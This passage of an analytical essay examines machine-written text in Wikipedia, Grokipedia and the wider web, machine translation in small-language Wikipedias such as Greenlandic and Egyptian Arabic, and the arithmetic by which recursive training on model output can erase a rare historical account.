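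*維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源* (林, 2026) summarises the procedure in the project's guide. A volunteer who notices a suspicious phrase or piece of formatting opens the cited sources. If the sources don't support the text, the volunteer finds out who added it and checks that person's other recent contributions. The guide recommends talking to the editor before assuming bad faith, and volunteers can take larger cases to a public noticeboard.

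In one such case, a model had written paragraphs of the article on a beetle, *Estola albosignata*, and cited real but irrelevant German and French sources. The French one was about a different organism. A volunteer has built a tool to look for such mismatches, but Lebleu says it makes mistakes too.

A high detector score is not enough for speedy deletion because detectors also flag human writing. Based on the figures from Brooks and colleagues, if a detector flags 5% of new articles and wrongly flags 1% of human-written ones, about one in five flagged articles was written by a person. Some AI-written articles can be identified without a detector. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* describes a banned account that belonged to an AI agent, a model that acts on its own through software. The agent's blog posts openly identified it as the writer of the articles.

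Checking sources in this way seldom reveals an omission. If an article on Coniston reports the Board's findings correctly but never mentions Kimber, every sentence will pass the check. The guideline protects the account of the September patrol only indirectly, by excluding articles because they are machine-written. A human author can also leave out the patrol.

Enforcement also takes a lot of work. Wiki Education's staff spent far longer cleaning up the flagged articles than the participants had probably spent making them. Chinese Wikipedia has its own clean-up project, but 林 reports that parts of it are still placeholders or in preparation. An edition with only a few active editors would struggle to do this work under any rules.

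### Machine-written sources

Wikipedia editors who write every word themselves can still cite machine-written text. The French technology news site Next has identified about 20,000 French-language news sites as largely AI-generated. LaLIST's *Sites d'infos générés par IA* (2026) reports that Wikipedia contained more than 30,000 references and footnotes to 2,187 of them.

That count shows that machine-written material can enter Wikipedia through cited sources even when machine-written articles are banned. For example, a news site could have a model paraphrase Wikipedia's article on Coniston, and an editor could then cite the paraphrase without noticing where it came from. Wikipedia would then be indirectly citing itself, despite its ban on doing so. The count does not show how many of the cited pages a model wrote, since a largely generated site may also carry human work, or how many of the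 pages were wrong.

Such sites could also distort due weight. Fifty generated summaries of the Board's report add no evidence to it, but an editor who mistook them for independent publications might conclude that Kimber's view was more marginal than it is. The policy calls for reliable sources, so the summaries should not count, but editors can exclude them only if they recognise them as generated.

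University of Maryland researchers also found AI text in established newspapers. They ran Pangram on 186,000 articles that 1,500 American newspapers published in the summer of 2025, and it detected AI text in more than 9%, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Pangram Dreams of a Slop-Free Future*. Visokay and colleagues report that most of it was in small local outlets. The local paper is often the only published source an encyclopedia can cite for events in a small town.

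### Grokipedia

A model writes Grokipedia, the encyclopedia from Elon Musk's company xAI, so no detection is needed to identify its text as machine-written. It opened in October 2025 with about 885,000 articles. An encyclopedia that gained 10,000 machine-written articles a year, as in the example above, would take almost 90 years to accumulate as many. One company can therefore add more machine-written reference text than a large number of careless volunteers.

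Many of Grokipedia's early articles were close copies of Wikipedia's and carried a notice saying so. A copied article on Coniston would have the same gaps as the original. When the model writes a new article, its choice of sources matters more, and that choice can be poor, since Indicator found citations of InfoWars. Grokipedia's account of any event could therefore match Wikipedia's or differ greatly from it.

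Jimmy Wales, the founder of Wikipedia, called Grokipedia a "cartoon imitation" of an encyclopedia (Sen and Strumpf, 2026, *Wikipedia Founder Sees No Threat From Musk's Grokipedia*). Wales obviously has a stake in the comparison, but his emphasis on human vetting has some merit. On Wikipedia, the editor FinnV3 could argue with another editor for months until the article on Andrew Jackson changed. When a model writes the articles, the result depends much more on how its operator has set it up.

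Central control could also help minority accounts. xAI could instruct its model to attribute conflicting claims to their sources and leave disputes open, as Creanga and colleagues did in their experiment on the Night Attack, and apply that instruction to every article at once. Wikipedia's volunteers would have to make the same change one article at a time.

Grokipedia's text also travels beyond its own site. By January 2026 ChatGPT was citing it in some answers, according to tests by the Guardian.

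### A quarter of the web's pages

The largest estimate for the web comes from Visokay and colleagues, who took 5,118,347 pages from 71 snapshots in Common Crawl's archive between January 2019 and August 2026. They left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of text, on which detectors are unreliable. After correcting for detector errors and weighting the sample to match the whole archive, they estimated that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that a model had written or edited.

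The share varied a good deal by type of page:

| Pages in August 2026 | Share with AI-generated or AI-edited text |
|---|---|
| On the most central sites | 11.6% |
| On the least central sites | 27.5% |
| In English only | 32.8% |
| With no English | 17.0% |
| On .com addresses | 29.5% |
| On .org addresses | 14.6% |
| On .edu addresses | 6.1% |
| On .gov addresses | 5.8% |

A site is more central if many other sites link to it, especially if those sites are central themselves. The most central tier has about 900 sites, including those of the Internet Archive, Harvard and the European Union. The least central tier contains 90% of all sites, including those of small businesses and local organisations, and personal pages. The difference between the tiers hardly changed when the researchers adjusted for language, page length and type of address.

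The two least central of the six tiers accounted for almost four-fifths of the increase since December 2021. Growth has sped up, from 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025 to 8.1 points a year since then.

Pew's estimate is much lower. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) used Open Pangram on English pages from the same archive and found signs of AI authorship on 10% of those from July 2026. Visokay and colleagues give 32.8% for English pages a month later. They point out that Pew reported the raw share of pages flagged, without correcting for the detector's errors. But that correction cannot explain the gap, since putting 10% into the formula above with Visokay and colleagues' error rates gives about 8%.

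The two teams probably set the detector differently. On pages from before ChatGPT, it flagged about 1% of .com pages for Pew but 4.5% of English-only pages for Visokay and colleagues, which suggests that Pew required stronger signs before counting a page. Pew also looked for pages that a model had written or substantially edited, while Visokay and colleagues included any text that a model had revised. The 24% is therefore best read as an estimate of the share of pages that a model wrote or revised, and the share written from scratch must be smaller.

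Visokay and colleagues also relied mostly on Open Pangram, although they used two detectors. In their fitted model, the other detector, Binoculars, flagged human and machine-written web pages at almost the same rate, so it contributed little. Their margin of error, from 22.9% to 24.4%, looks too narrow because the estimate depends so much on one detector and on how much AI editing makes a page count as machine-written.

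Studies of new web pages also show a clear rise in machine-written text. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI in over a third of the pages published since ChatGPT's release. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports on a study of 55,400 English articles and lists by the firm Graphite. Graphite found that 35.9% of new ones were written mainly by AI within a year of ChatGPT's release, and 48% within two years. The share has stayed at around half since early 2025.

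Even when the machine-written share of new articles is steady, the share of the whole web can still rise as new pages are added to the old ones. Visokay and colleagues found that this growth was speeding up, which a steady share of new articles would not by itself explain. Site owners may be publishing more pages or using models to rewrite old ones. The fastest growth may also be on shop and business pages, which Graphite did not count.

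### Local and community history sites

A local historical society's website will usually be in one of the least central tiers because few prominent sites link to it, and so will many sites where families and communities publish their own accounts. The share of these historical pages that models have written or edited may be lower than the 27.5% reported for such tiers. The tiers also include businesses, such as a Louisville dog-walking service and a German hair salon, and a business seeking customers has more reason to generate pages in bulk than a volunteer recording local history.

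Visokay and colleagues did not sort pages by subject or check their accuracy, so their study cannot show how much history on the web is machine-written or what that history leaves out. The low figures for .edu and .gov addresses are also little reassurance about Coniston, because those addresses belong mostly to American institutions, and Australian universities use addresses ending in .au.

The 27.5% figure also combines uses that could have opposite effects. A volunteer might type up a grandmother's account of 1928 and ask a chatbot to fix the spelling, which would put an unpublished account online. Another might ask the chatbot for "a short history of the district" and paste in the reply. A detector could flag both pages, though only the first adds historical information from outside the model.

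Even if community historians wrote every page themselves, machine-written text elsewhere could make their accounts a smaller share of what is written about an event. Suppose that two of ten pages on Coniston describe the September patrol, and travel sites then add ten generated summaries that leave it out. For a model trained on all twenty pages, the share that describes the patrol would fall from a fifth to a tenth, even though nobody deleted anything. The effect would be smaller if a developer's filters removed the summaries, and larger if the filters ranked their tidy prose above the testimony.

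The lower share on pages without English may not apply to every community that publishes in its own language, because the estimate pools all those languages. The test collection used for the estimate covers only a few of them, including Chinese, German, Russian and Italian, and no error rate has been measured for Warlpiri. A researcher could learn more by listing the websites of historical societies and Aboriginal organisations, comparing each with its archived copies from before ChatGPT, and reading the changed pages to see whether the testimony is still there.

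## Machine translation in small-language Wikipedias

A faulty Wikipedia article matters more in a *low-resource language*, one with little digital text available for training, than in English, where it is a tiny part of the text from which models learn. Wikipedia may supply much of the training text in a low-resource language, and people who cannot read such languages have filled some editions with machine translation. If developers train a translation system on those pages, it may learn the mistakes and repeat them when someone uses it to write another article. This is the closest anyone has come to observing the whole loop, though some steps are still inferred.

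### Why a small edition matters so much

The rest of the web is often a poor substitute for Wikipedia. *Quality at a Glance* (2021) reports an audit of samples in 205 languages from five multilingual corpora. For 87 of these languages, less than half of the text was usable, and for 15, none of it was in the right language. A Wikipedia edition is already labelled by language, and anyone can download all of it.

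Language models may depend on Wikipedia even for a language with tens of millions of speakers. *Nile-Chat* (2025), a family of Egyptian Arabic models, used about 80 million words from Egyptian Arabic Wikipedia and 439 million from the Egyptian part of the web corpus FineWeb2. This ratio, about two words from Wikipedia for every eleven from the web, is far higher than in Olmo 3's main mix.

Wikipedia also affects which web pages developers keep. *How Good is Your Wikipedia?* (Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2024) points out that developers used Wikipedia text to train a program that sorts Common Crawl by language. If such a program learned from garbled Greenlandic, it might accept garbled pages from elsewhere and reject good ones.

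Some small languages have resources outside Wikipedia. Oqaasileriffik, Greenland's language authority, lists a corpus, dictionaries, a spellchecker and its own translator. For Inuktitut, a related language of northern Canada, Microsoft worked with the government of Nunavut on a community-owned translation memory, a store of existing translations. A machine translator trained mainly on such material is less exposed to bad Wikipedia articles.

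### The closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia

In 2025 MIT Technology Review investigated machine translation in small Wikipedias. According to Eurac Research's *Greenland*, the investigation showed that people who did not speak Greenlandic had used translation tools to fill much of the Greenlandic edition. The articles contained grammatical errors, meaningless words and absurd claims. Kenneth Wehr, who tried to rescue the edition, found that many pages looked like Greenlandic only to people who did not know the language, so those who posted them could not see the problem.

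On 12 September 2025, a member of Wikimedia's Language Committee announced that it had accepted a proposal to close the Greenlandic Wikipedia. In the decision, quoted in *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*, the committee cited both machine-generated text and a lack of Greenlandic contributors. Greenlandic has roughly 60,000 speakers, but only one or two Greenlanders had contributed in two decades. Contributors had first used experimental Greenlandic translators and later tools such as Google Translate, often producing nonsense that could misrepresent the language. The only active administrator, who had academic expertise in Greenlandic, had to keep finding and deleting this material. The committee moved what remained to the Incubator, where volunteers develop new editions until they are ready to launch.

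There is good evidence that faulty translations entered Wikipedia. Eurac Research also describes a "doom loop", in which developers scrape the bad text and train new models on it, and those models produce worse translations. The loop is an argument rather than a documented effect, because Eurac Research names no system that got worse after training on these pages.

Closing an edition does not remove the copies that developers have already downloaded, and new copies may still appear. A November 2025 proposal on Wikimedia Phabricator (2025), where Wikimedia's engineers track their work, would stop Wikimedia Enterprise, which supplies Wikipedia data to other organisations, from making snapshots of closed editions. The engineers later moved it to a column for blocked or paused work.

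### Bots that wrote encyclopedias

Mass automation on Wikipedia is much older than ChatGPT. *Machines in the Margins* (Reeves and Simperl, 2025) notes that the first Wikipedia bot wrote articles from US census results. Such a bot inserts each place's name and population into a fixed sentence, so it can produce thousands of articles without a language model. Automated tools created more than half of the articles in the Serbo-Croatian and Vietnamese editions.

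Tatariya and colleagues measured how much text of this kind Wikipedia contains. In every edition except English, they removed characters from the wrong script, and then removed articles that were identical or nearly identical to others. This eliminated 29% of the articles but only 12% of the characters, because most of the deleted articles were short. The Yorùbá edition lost almost 60% of its 33,819 articles, many of which contained only the word for "Reference". The edition in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, lost 80% of its 6.1 million articles. According to an earlier estimate, bots had written 99% of that edition.

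Bot-written articles are dull, but their population figures are right if the bot copies the census table correctly. A mistake in the bot's template appears in every article, and correcting the template can fix them all. A translation program can make a different mistake in each sentence, so someone who knows the language has to read everything. The filters that Tatariya and colleagues used would catch the bot's articles but miss most of the mistranslated ones.

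### From a template to a training corpus

Egyptian Arabic Wikipedia is the best-documented case of machine-translated articles reaching a later model. *Leveraging Corpus Metadata to Detect Template-based Translation* (Alshahrani, Haroon and colleagues, 2024) reports that two registered users created more than 95% of the edition's 1.6 million articles. One of these users, HitomiAkane, created 1,436,430. The two put English content into simple templates and ran it through Google Translate, mostly without checking the result. About half of the edition's articles had fewer than 50 words.

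Both users were administrators of the edition until May 2020, when Wikipedia's global administrators removed their powers for abuse and for creating articles in bulk without authorisation. The articles remained, and because ordinary accounts had posted them, Wikipedia's records listed nearly all of them as written by people. A developer who excluded only articles credited to bots would have kept almost all of them.

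The developers of *Nile-Chat* used a snapshot from September 2024, which still had over 1.6 million pages more than four years after the two users lost their powers. In this case, a translation program produced the text, users published it, and developers trained a later model on the edition that contained it. But the translated articles were so short that they made up a smaller share of the edition's words than of its articles.

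### Whether later models became worse

In the closest thing to a controlled test, Tatariya and colleagues trained two small models for each of 50 languages, one on the full Wikipedia edition and one on the filtered version, then tested how well each sorted texts by topic. Most scores hardly changed, which suggests that the deleted text contributed little. Filtering improved the Cebuano model's score by 12%, so the repetitive articles had apparently made that model worse.

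Filtering had the opposite effect on Acehnese, a language of Indonesia. The Acehnese edition had only 13,000 articles, and when the researchers removed more than half of them, the model's score fell by about as much as the Cebuano model's had risen. In a second experiment, they used a larger model already trained on many other languages, and the filtered text gave the better result. Poor text can therefore help a model trained from scratch on one language but harm a model already trained on many others.

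These tests are good evidence that low-quality Wikipedia text can harm a model, but they do not isolate the damage caused by mistranslation, because the filters mainly removed repeated text. A model can also sort texts by topic without being able to write a grammatical sentence, so the test might miss the kind of damage people feared for Greenlandic.

Alshahrani, Alshahrani and colleagues (2023), in *Performance Implications of Using Unrepresentative Corpora in Arabic Natural Language Processing*, compared models trained on three Arabic editions. Their models represented each word as a list of numbers and used these to complete analogies, such as "Cairo is to Egypt as Rabat is to…". The results for one common type of model were:

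| Edition | Articles | Words | Analogies completed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Arabic | 1,197,467 | 259 million | 53.9% |
| Egyptian Arabic | 1,616,530 | 66 million | 13.9% |
| Moroccan Arabic | 6,426 | 0.7 million | 1.9% |

The Egyptian edition had the most articles, but the model trained on it did far worse than the one trained on the Standard Arabic edition. The comparison cannot show how much of this gap was due to translation, because the Standard Arabic edition had four times as many words and bots had created about 40% of its articles.

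Even competent translation can change what a model learns. In *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (2026), a small model trained on original English text scored 67.1% on a set of English grammar tests. Models trained on English translations from Javanese and Upper Sorbian, a minority language of Germany, scored 65.3% and 63.3%. These differences are small, but English is a favorable case because translation programs handle it better than almost any other language and models have plenty of original English to learn from.

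Translation programs also favour common word forms. *Losing our Tail, Again* (Vanmassenhove, 2025) describes experiments in which programs translating "president" into French chose the masculine *président* far more often than the feminine *présidente*, and the feminine plural disappeared. Greenlandic often uses one long word where English needs a sentence, so many of its correct words are rare. This gives some support to the argument that speakers of small languages will encounter model collapse first, though experiments in French cannot show how quickly Greenlandic would deteriorate.

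Nobody has shown that suspect Wikipedia pages made a commercial translation system worse at Greenlandic or Inuktitut. A researcher could test this by training two copies of a system, one with those pages and one without, and asking fluent speakers to rate the translations without knowing which copy produced them. To establish the full feedback loop, someone would also have to find the worse system's output in a later version of Wikipedia.

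### A good translation of someone else's history

Besides introducing bad grammar, machine translation can copy a one-sided account into another language. Suppose volunteers started a Wikipedia in Warlpiri and translated the English article on Coniston into it. If the English article gave the Board of Enquiry's version and left out the September patrol, even a perfect translation would repeat that version and that omission. Better software would repair the damage to the language, but Warlpiri readers would still get an outsider's account of what happened to their own families.

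Egyptian Arabic is again the closest example. In a conference poster, *Learning From Arabic Corpora But Not Always From Arabic Speakers*, Alshahrani, Wali and Matthews asked whose views the Arabic editions represent. They argue that choosing to write about one topic instead of another reflects the author's values, even when each article is factual. By that argument, translating articles in bulk from English gives an Egyptian encyclopedia the priorities of English-speaking editors. The 2024 study of the template translations goes further and argues that the articles do not represent Egyptians or their culture.

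The counts of who created the articles support the point about topics well, but they are much weaker evidence that a translation displaced an Egyptian account of any historical event. Showing that would require comparing articles on particular events with what Egyptian authors had written about them, which these studies did not do. Many of the translated articles were also too short to give much of an account. If no Egyptian had written about a subject, a short translation added an outside view without removing a local one, and an Egyptian editor could still expand it.

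Displacement could instead happen in the models. Alexander Popov appears more often in models' answers about the invention of radio when the question is in Russian, probably because Russian text gives him more prominence. If most Russian text were translated from English, this difference would probably shrink. The same could happen in a smaller language whose training text came mostly from translated articles, but no experiment has tested this.

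Writing in a community's language does not guarantee that everyone in the community has a say. Eurac Research notes that Greenland's official standard is based on the west coast dialect. People in East Greenland speak Tunumiisut, which west coast speakers have trouble understanding, and vice versa. Some East Greenlanders feel excluded from nation-building. An encyclopedia written in fluent Greenlandic entirely by west coast authors could still omit an East Greenlandic account.

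### When translation works

The case for translation is strong despite these failures. Someone who reads only a small language can't use an English article about vaccines or contract law, and a handful of volunteers could never write everything such a reader might want to know. Translated drafts let the volunteers spend their time correcting and adding to articles. Translation also produces more text in the language, which, as the first Acehnese result suggests, can help a model that has very little else to train on.

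The quality of a small edition seems to depend mainly on having enough people who can read what the software produces and are willing to reject it. Greenlandic Wikipedia had one active administrator trying to keep up with everyone who had access to machine translation. Tatariya and colleagues put the editions of 113 of the world's lowest-resource languages in their top tier, and suggest that dedicated volunteers are the reason. The tiers measure how much repeated or wrong-script text an edition contains, so a high rank does not prove that the articles are accurate, but it does show that a small edition can avoid filling up with repeated text.

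Healthier editions can also use automation. An approved bot created about a third of the articles on Moroccan Arabic Wikipedia, yet that edition had the most varied vocabulary of the three Arabic editions in the 2024 study. It had fewer than 10,000 articles, which a small group of editors might be able to read, while the Egyptian edition had more than 160 times as many.

Nawat is an Indigenous language spoken mainly in El Salvador. Global Voices' *Nawat language now has its own Wikipedia* (2026) reports that the Nawat edition spent 16 years in the Incubator, many of them dormant, until a group revived it by organising the community and training contributors. The Wikimedia Foundation recognised the edition in January 2026. Before a project can leave the Incubator and launch, it has to show that it is viable and that speakers want it. If the same speakers go on to use machine translation, they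 will at least be able to tell whether the result is Nawat, and they may know of events that no English article mentions.

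## The arithmetic of losing a rare account over generations

A rare account can disappear from the training data by chance, because each new corpus holds only a sample of what a model might have written. It can also fade because each generation of models slightly favours the common version. Simple arithmetic shows how fast each kind of loss would happen and what would stop it.

The numbers in this example are invented, since nobody has measured them for a real event. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 passages about Coniston, each giving one version of events, and 100 of them describe killings on the September patrol. That account then has a 10% share.

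### Losing an account by chance

Imagine a model with no preference at all. It has learned the exact share of each version and picks versions at random in those proportions. If an account has share q, each generated text leaves it out with probability 1 − q. The probability that M independent texts all leave it out is

chance of absence = (1 − q)^M

If each text has a one in 1,000 chance of including an account, the chance that a batch of 1,000 texts omits it entirely is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. When each new batch replaces the earlier training data, the next model learns only from that batch, so an account missing from it cannot return.

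However, the average share does not change. About 37% of such batches contain no text with the account, 37% contain one and 26% contain two or more, for an average of one. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) proves that, in general, chance alone does not lower a rare form's average share. Chance still hurts the account because later batches can undo a gain but not a complete loss.

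Geneticists use the same arithmetic, called the Wright–Fisher model, for gene variants in a small population. *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) explains that one variant eventually takes over and the others vanish, even if none has an advantage. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (Seddik, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves the equivalent for a simple language model under replacement, and shows that each version's chance of being the only one left equals its original share. The account of the September patrol would therefore have a 10% chance of becoming the only version and a 90% chance of disappearing.

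Under Seddik and colleagues' formula, the average time until only one version remains is at least 360 generations if each generation has 1,000 passages. With 20 passages, two of them about the patrol, that average is at least about eight generations.

Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, found that the time a model takes to forget an item grows roughly in line with the number of times the item occurred in the original data. For a rare item with λ original occurrences, their result gives approximately

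chance of loss within k generations = exp(−λ g_k), where g_1 = 1 and g_k = 1 − exp(−g_(k−1))

This produces the following figures for replacement without any preference between versions:

| Original passages with the account | Lost after 1 generation | Lost within 5 | Lost within 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 73% | 84% |
| 10 | under 0.01% | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | practically never | practically never | practically never |

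An account that appears in 100 independent passages is unlikely to be lost by chance over any period that matters, but one that appears in a single passage is at risk from the first generation.

### What counts as a large sample

A training corpus of billions of documents can still miss a rare account by chance, because the risk depends almost entirely on q × M, the expected number of passages containing it. If that number is three, the chance of missing the account is about 5%, whether the corpus has 1,000 passages on Coniston or ten billion on everything. A larger corpus protects the account only if it includes more passages about the patrol. Seddik and colleagues make a related point about contexts, the stretches of text that a model has to continue. The more contexts a corpus covers, the fewer examples it has of each, and the sooner chance can eliminate the variety in any one of them.

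Copies do not add to the sample either. If a travel site generates one summary of Coniston and 200 other sites reprint it, the 201 pages contain only one draw from the model. An obscure event may therefore have hundreds of pages about it but only a few dozen independent texts.

Keeping some of the old text makes chance much less dangerous. When a fraction α of the corpus is new synthetic text and the rest stays, Riis gives the variance of the account's share after one generation as

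variance = α² q(1 − q) / M

If an account appears in 10% of a corpus and 1,000 new texts replace the whole corpus, the account's share typically changes by about 0.95 percentage points. If the new texts replace only a quarter of the corpus, the share typically changes by about 0.24 points. Even if none of the new texts include the account, it remains in the three-quarters of the corpus that was not replaced.

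New human text helps even more. *A theoretical basis for model collapse in recursive training* (Borkar, 2025) shows that any steady supply of outside data, however small, keeps the long-run average at the outside source's proportions, while training without it leads to total collapse. But this result covers only the average, so an account with a 10% share could still be over-represented in some corpora and absent from others.

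Without human text, larger batches can slow the damage. Xu, He and Cheng (2025), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, find that batches must grow faster than linearly to stop chance errors from adding up without limit. In their simplest example, doubling the batch every generation limits the total error to twice that of a model trained on the original data. If the training method is biased, the batches must grow even faster.

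Real models do not copy their training data as exactly as this arithmetic assumes. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) measured how they differ and describes real learners as Wright–Fisher sampling plus a bias that can go either way. Its neural text generators gave some probability to items they had never seen, so they lost variety more slowly than chance predicts but also preserved spurious variants. A model might likewise write that police shot people in September 1928 after every text about the shootings had disappeared, but that would be a guess about frontier policing, unconnected to Dick Kimber's interviews.

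A model can also lose an account while keeping all its vocabulary. Riis points out that the longer runs of words a model needs to reproduce a phrase are often the first to disappear. The model then relies on shorter runs and writes something fluent but generic. In a corpus on Coniston, the sentence connecting "Murray", "September" and "shot" may disappear even though all three words will survive.

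### Favouring the common version

Sharpening can remove an account even when the sample is infinitely large. One source of it is *temperature*, a setting that controls how strongly a model favours its most probable outputs. Marchi, Soatto and colleagues (2024), in *Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning*, write its effect as raising every probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescaling the results to add up to one. With only two versions, this is the same as

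new odds = (old odds)^(1/T)

An account with a 10% share has odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111. Sampling at T = 0.7, the temperature *Silent Collapse in Recursive Learning Systems* (2026) used to generate text for its training experiment, raises those odds to the power 1/0.7. This gives odds of 0.043, or a share of 4.2%. If the next model learns only from this output and samples at the same temperature, the share falls to 1.1%, and one generation later to 0.2%. Each generation loses a larger fraction of the remaining share because the same power reduces smaller odds proportionally more.

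The exponent in this calculation stands for anything that favors common versions between one corpus and the next, which could include top-p sampling, post-training, quality filters, or people's choices about which answers to publish. It is not literally a temperature. Temperature acts on single tokens, and a version of history takes many tokens to tell, so the effect on a whole account could be stronger or weaker.

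Some of this preference can arise in training. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) points out that a model trained on exact samples of its own output does not sharpen on average. In the paper's standard set-up, which used top-p sampling and trained the model on each of its answers twice, the model kept 79.5% of its entropy, a measure of how varied its answers are, in each round. Turning off top-p raised this to 85.6%, while training on each answer only once raised it to 94.4%, so repetition mattered more than the sampling rule. That is a reason for caution when developers repeat favoured pages, although these are mostly pages they consider good, not a model's own answers.

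An exponent of 1 favours neither common nor rare versions, while an exponent below 1 favours rare ones, including false ones. Riis distinguishes publication that merely reflects what is typical from publication that rewards quality, correctness or novelty. The second kind can preserve structure that the first erases. An editor who sent back every article on Coniston that lacked Aboriginal testimony would lower the exponent, possibly below 1.

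### Adding human text

Now let a fraction h of each corpus be new human writing that still gives the account 10%. The rest is the latest model's output. The share in the next corpus is then

next share = h × 10% + (1 − h) × sharpened share

The table compares this with replacement and with accumulation, in which each generation adds a synthetic batch as large as the original corpus and no human text. The figures are illustrative. They use an exponent of 1/0.7 and ignore chance.

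| Setting | Start | After 1 generation | After 2 | After 3 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement, no human text | 10% | 4.2% | 1.1% | 0.2% | towards zero |
| Each corpus 10% new human text | 10% | 4.7% | 2.2% | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| Each corpus 75% new human text | 10% | 8.5% | 8.3% | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| Accumulation, no new human text | 10% | 7.1% | 5.5% | 4.6% | towards zero, slowly |

Human text sets a minimum for the account's share of the corpus. If a tenth of the corpus is human-written and the account makes up 10% of that text, its share of the whole cannot fall below 1%. In that row, model output adds less than 0.2 percentage points to the minimum, so nearly all that remains of the account comes from human writers.

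Sharpening differs most from chance here. Borkar's result implies that even a small amount of human text would keep the account's average share at 10% if models had no preference. With sharpening, the account's share falls to 1.2% when one-tenth of the corpus is human-written.

The shares in the table also overstate how often readers would see the account, because they describe the corpus, not the models' answers. When the corpus settles at 8.3%, a model that learns from and sharpens it will give the account in only 3.1% of its answers. Someone who checked only the corpus might conclude that little had been lost.

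If text accumulates, the original 100 passages describing the patrol stay in the corpus. After ten generations, the corpus would have 11,000 passages on Coniston. The number describing the patrol would have more than doubled to about 240, but their share would have dropped to 2.2%. Marchi and colleagues (2024), who also let data accumulate, find that without enough outside text, even a slight preference for common outputs eventually pushes the share of nearly everything else towards zero. If there is no such preference and no systematic error in training, the shares drift only a limited distance from where they started, and a larger original dataset reduces the drift.

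A weaker preference slows the loss considerably. With an exponent of 1/0.9, replacement would reduce the account's share to 8.0%, 6.2% and 4.7% over three generations. In a corpus with 10% human text, the share would settle at about 2.5%. That is twice the level under the stronger preference, but a quarter of the share human writers give the account.

### When feedback amplifies a bias

Taori and Hashimoto (2023), in *Data Feedback Loops*, studied the same problem with growing datasets and real models. They begin with photographs of women who could be either doctors or nurses, two-thirds of them tagged as nurses. A model that always chooses the likelier tag will tag every new photograph "nurse". Once it has tagged as many new photographs as the collection originally held, nurses make up 83% of the total. A model that tags at random in the original proportions keeps nurses at 67%, though it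 will often be wrong about a particular woman.

Taori and Hashimoto call a training method *faithful* if the share of something in a model's output stays close to its share in the training data. Let δ be the largest gap between the two. If each round adds m human examples and k from the model, and if δ does not grow as the dataset does, the model's output can never differ from the human data on average by more than

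(m + k) / m × δ

The limit is twice the original gap when half the new examples come from the model, and five times when four-fifths do.

They tested this on three tasks. In image classification, where half the pictures showed dogs, the share that the model labelled as dogs rose by only 0.8 percentage points over many rounds, even though the model supplied 80% of the new labels. The bias grew much more when the model described people in photographs. For a set of activities in which 70% of the people were labelled female, the first model predicted 90%, and after 16 rounds the figure was 97%. Over the same rounds, the model labelled a growing share of people as male in activities with a male majority.

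That last result suggests that sharpening favours whichever version is already common in a given setting, so it need not spread a single version everywhere. For example, answers about the invention of radio could come to credit Popov more often in Russian and Marconi more often in English.

In the third task, a small language model completed sentences. The average number of quotation marks in its output, a rough sign of repetitive text, rose from 0.4 to 0.6 with top-p sampling and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation as a whole. The beam search increase exceeded the theoretical limit because beam search does not meet the faithfulness condition. Top-p sampling did much better, but it would not help an account rare enough to fall below its cutoff.

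In the Coniston example, the account's share is 10% in human text and 4.2% in the first model's answers, a gap of 5.8 points. Taori and Hashimoto use the first model's gap as a practical estimate of δ. If 75% of new text is human, the limit is then 7.8 points, and the account's share in the worked example settles 6.9 points below its share in human text. If only 10% is human, the limit is 58 points, which is uninformative because the account can lose at most 10.

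Faithfulness is an odd goal for an encyclopedia anyway. A perfectly faithful model would mention the September patrol in one of every ten articles. Readers would be better off if all ten mentioned it and explained the evidence.

### How much synthetic text is tolerable

The percentage of new human text needed depends on how much loss one is willing to accept, so no percentage is safe in general. With an exponent of 1/0.7, a corpus would need about 41% new human text to keep the account at half its share in human text, and about 85% to keep it at nine-tenths.

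Formal guarantees require far more human text. *Preventing Model Collapse* (Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026) derives a ratio of human to synthetic text above which a model is certain to converge to a stable mixture. The required ratio rises steeply as the rarest item gets rarer. If we assume perfect learning and a temperature of 0.7, the formula gives a ratio of more than 280 to 1 for a 10% account and more than 28,000 to 1 for a 1% account. But meeting this ratio is sufficient for convergence, not necessary. The simple calculation for a 10% account also settles down with three parts human text to one part synthetic, and even with one part human to nine.

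Seddik and colleagues are similarly strict for models that learn from the original data plus the latest model's output. They conclude that synthetic text should be exponentially scarcer than real text if every later model is to stay close to the first. Their condition is stricter than Borkar's, which any steady amount of outside data satisfies, even though their theory includes no sharpening. This is because they limit how far a model is expected to stray in any generation, while Borkar's theorem covers the average over many generations. An account that appeared in every other generation of models could satisfy Borkar's theorem and still be missing when a reader asked about it.

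### When a small decline crosses a threshold

The worked example assumes that a model learns an account in proportion to its share, however small. But models may need to see a fact a minimum number of times to retain it. Gu and colleagues found that a small model's recall collapsed between 89 and 80 appearances. With such a threshold, a modest decline in an account's share could cause a model to lose it completely.

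Suppose that every corpus is the same size and has 1,000 passages on Coniston, and that a model learns of the patrol only if at least 85 of them describe it. With 75% human text, the account falls from 100 passages to just over 85 after one generation and to 83 after two, when the model no longer learns of it. The model then writes nothing about the patrol, so the next corpus has only the 75 passages from human writers, who describe it as often as before. As long as the threshold stays at 85, the count stays at 75 and no later model mentions the patrol.

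Larger models could prevent this. Gu and colleagues' formula implies that a model ten times the size would need only about six passages. A corpus with 10% human text would still contain enough, since the number of passages there settles at about 12. Under pure replacement, the number would still fall below six by the third generation. Whether models lose the account therefore depends partly on whether they grow faster than its share of the corpus shrinks.

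Accumulation protects a rare account less than the number of surviving passages suggests. In Gu and colleagues' results, a fact's share of the text matters most, and that share keeps falling. Developers would have to give the old passages extra weight as well as keep them.

### What one would need to measure

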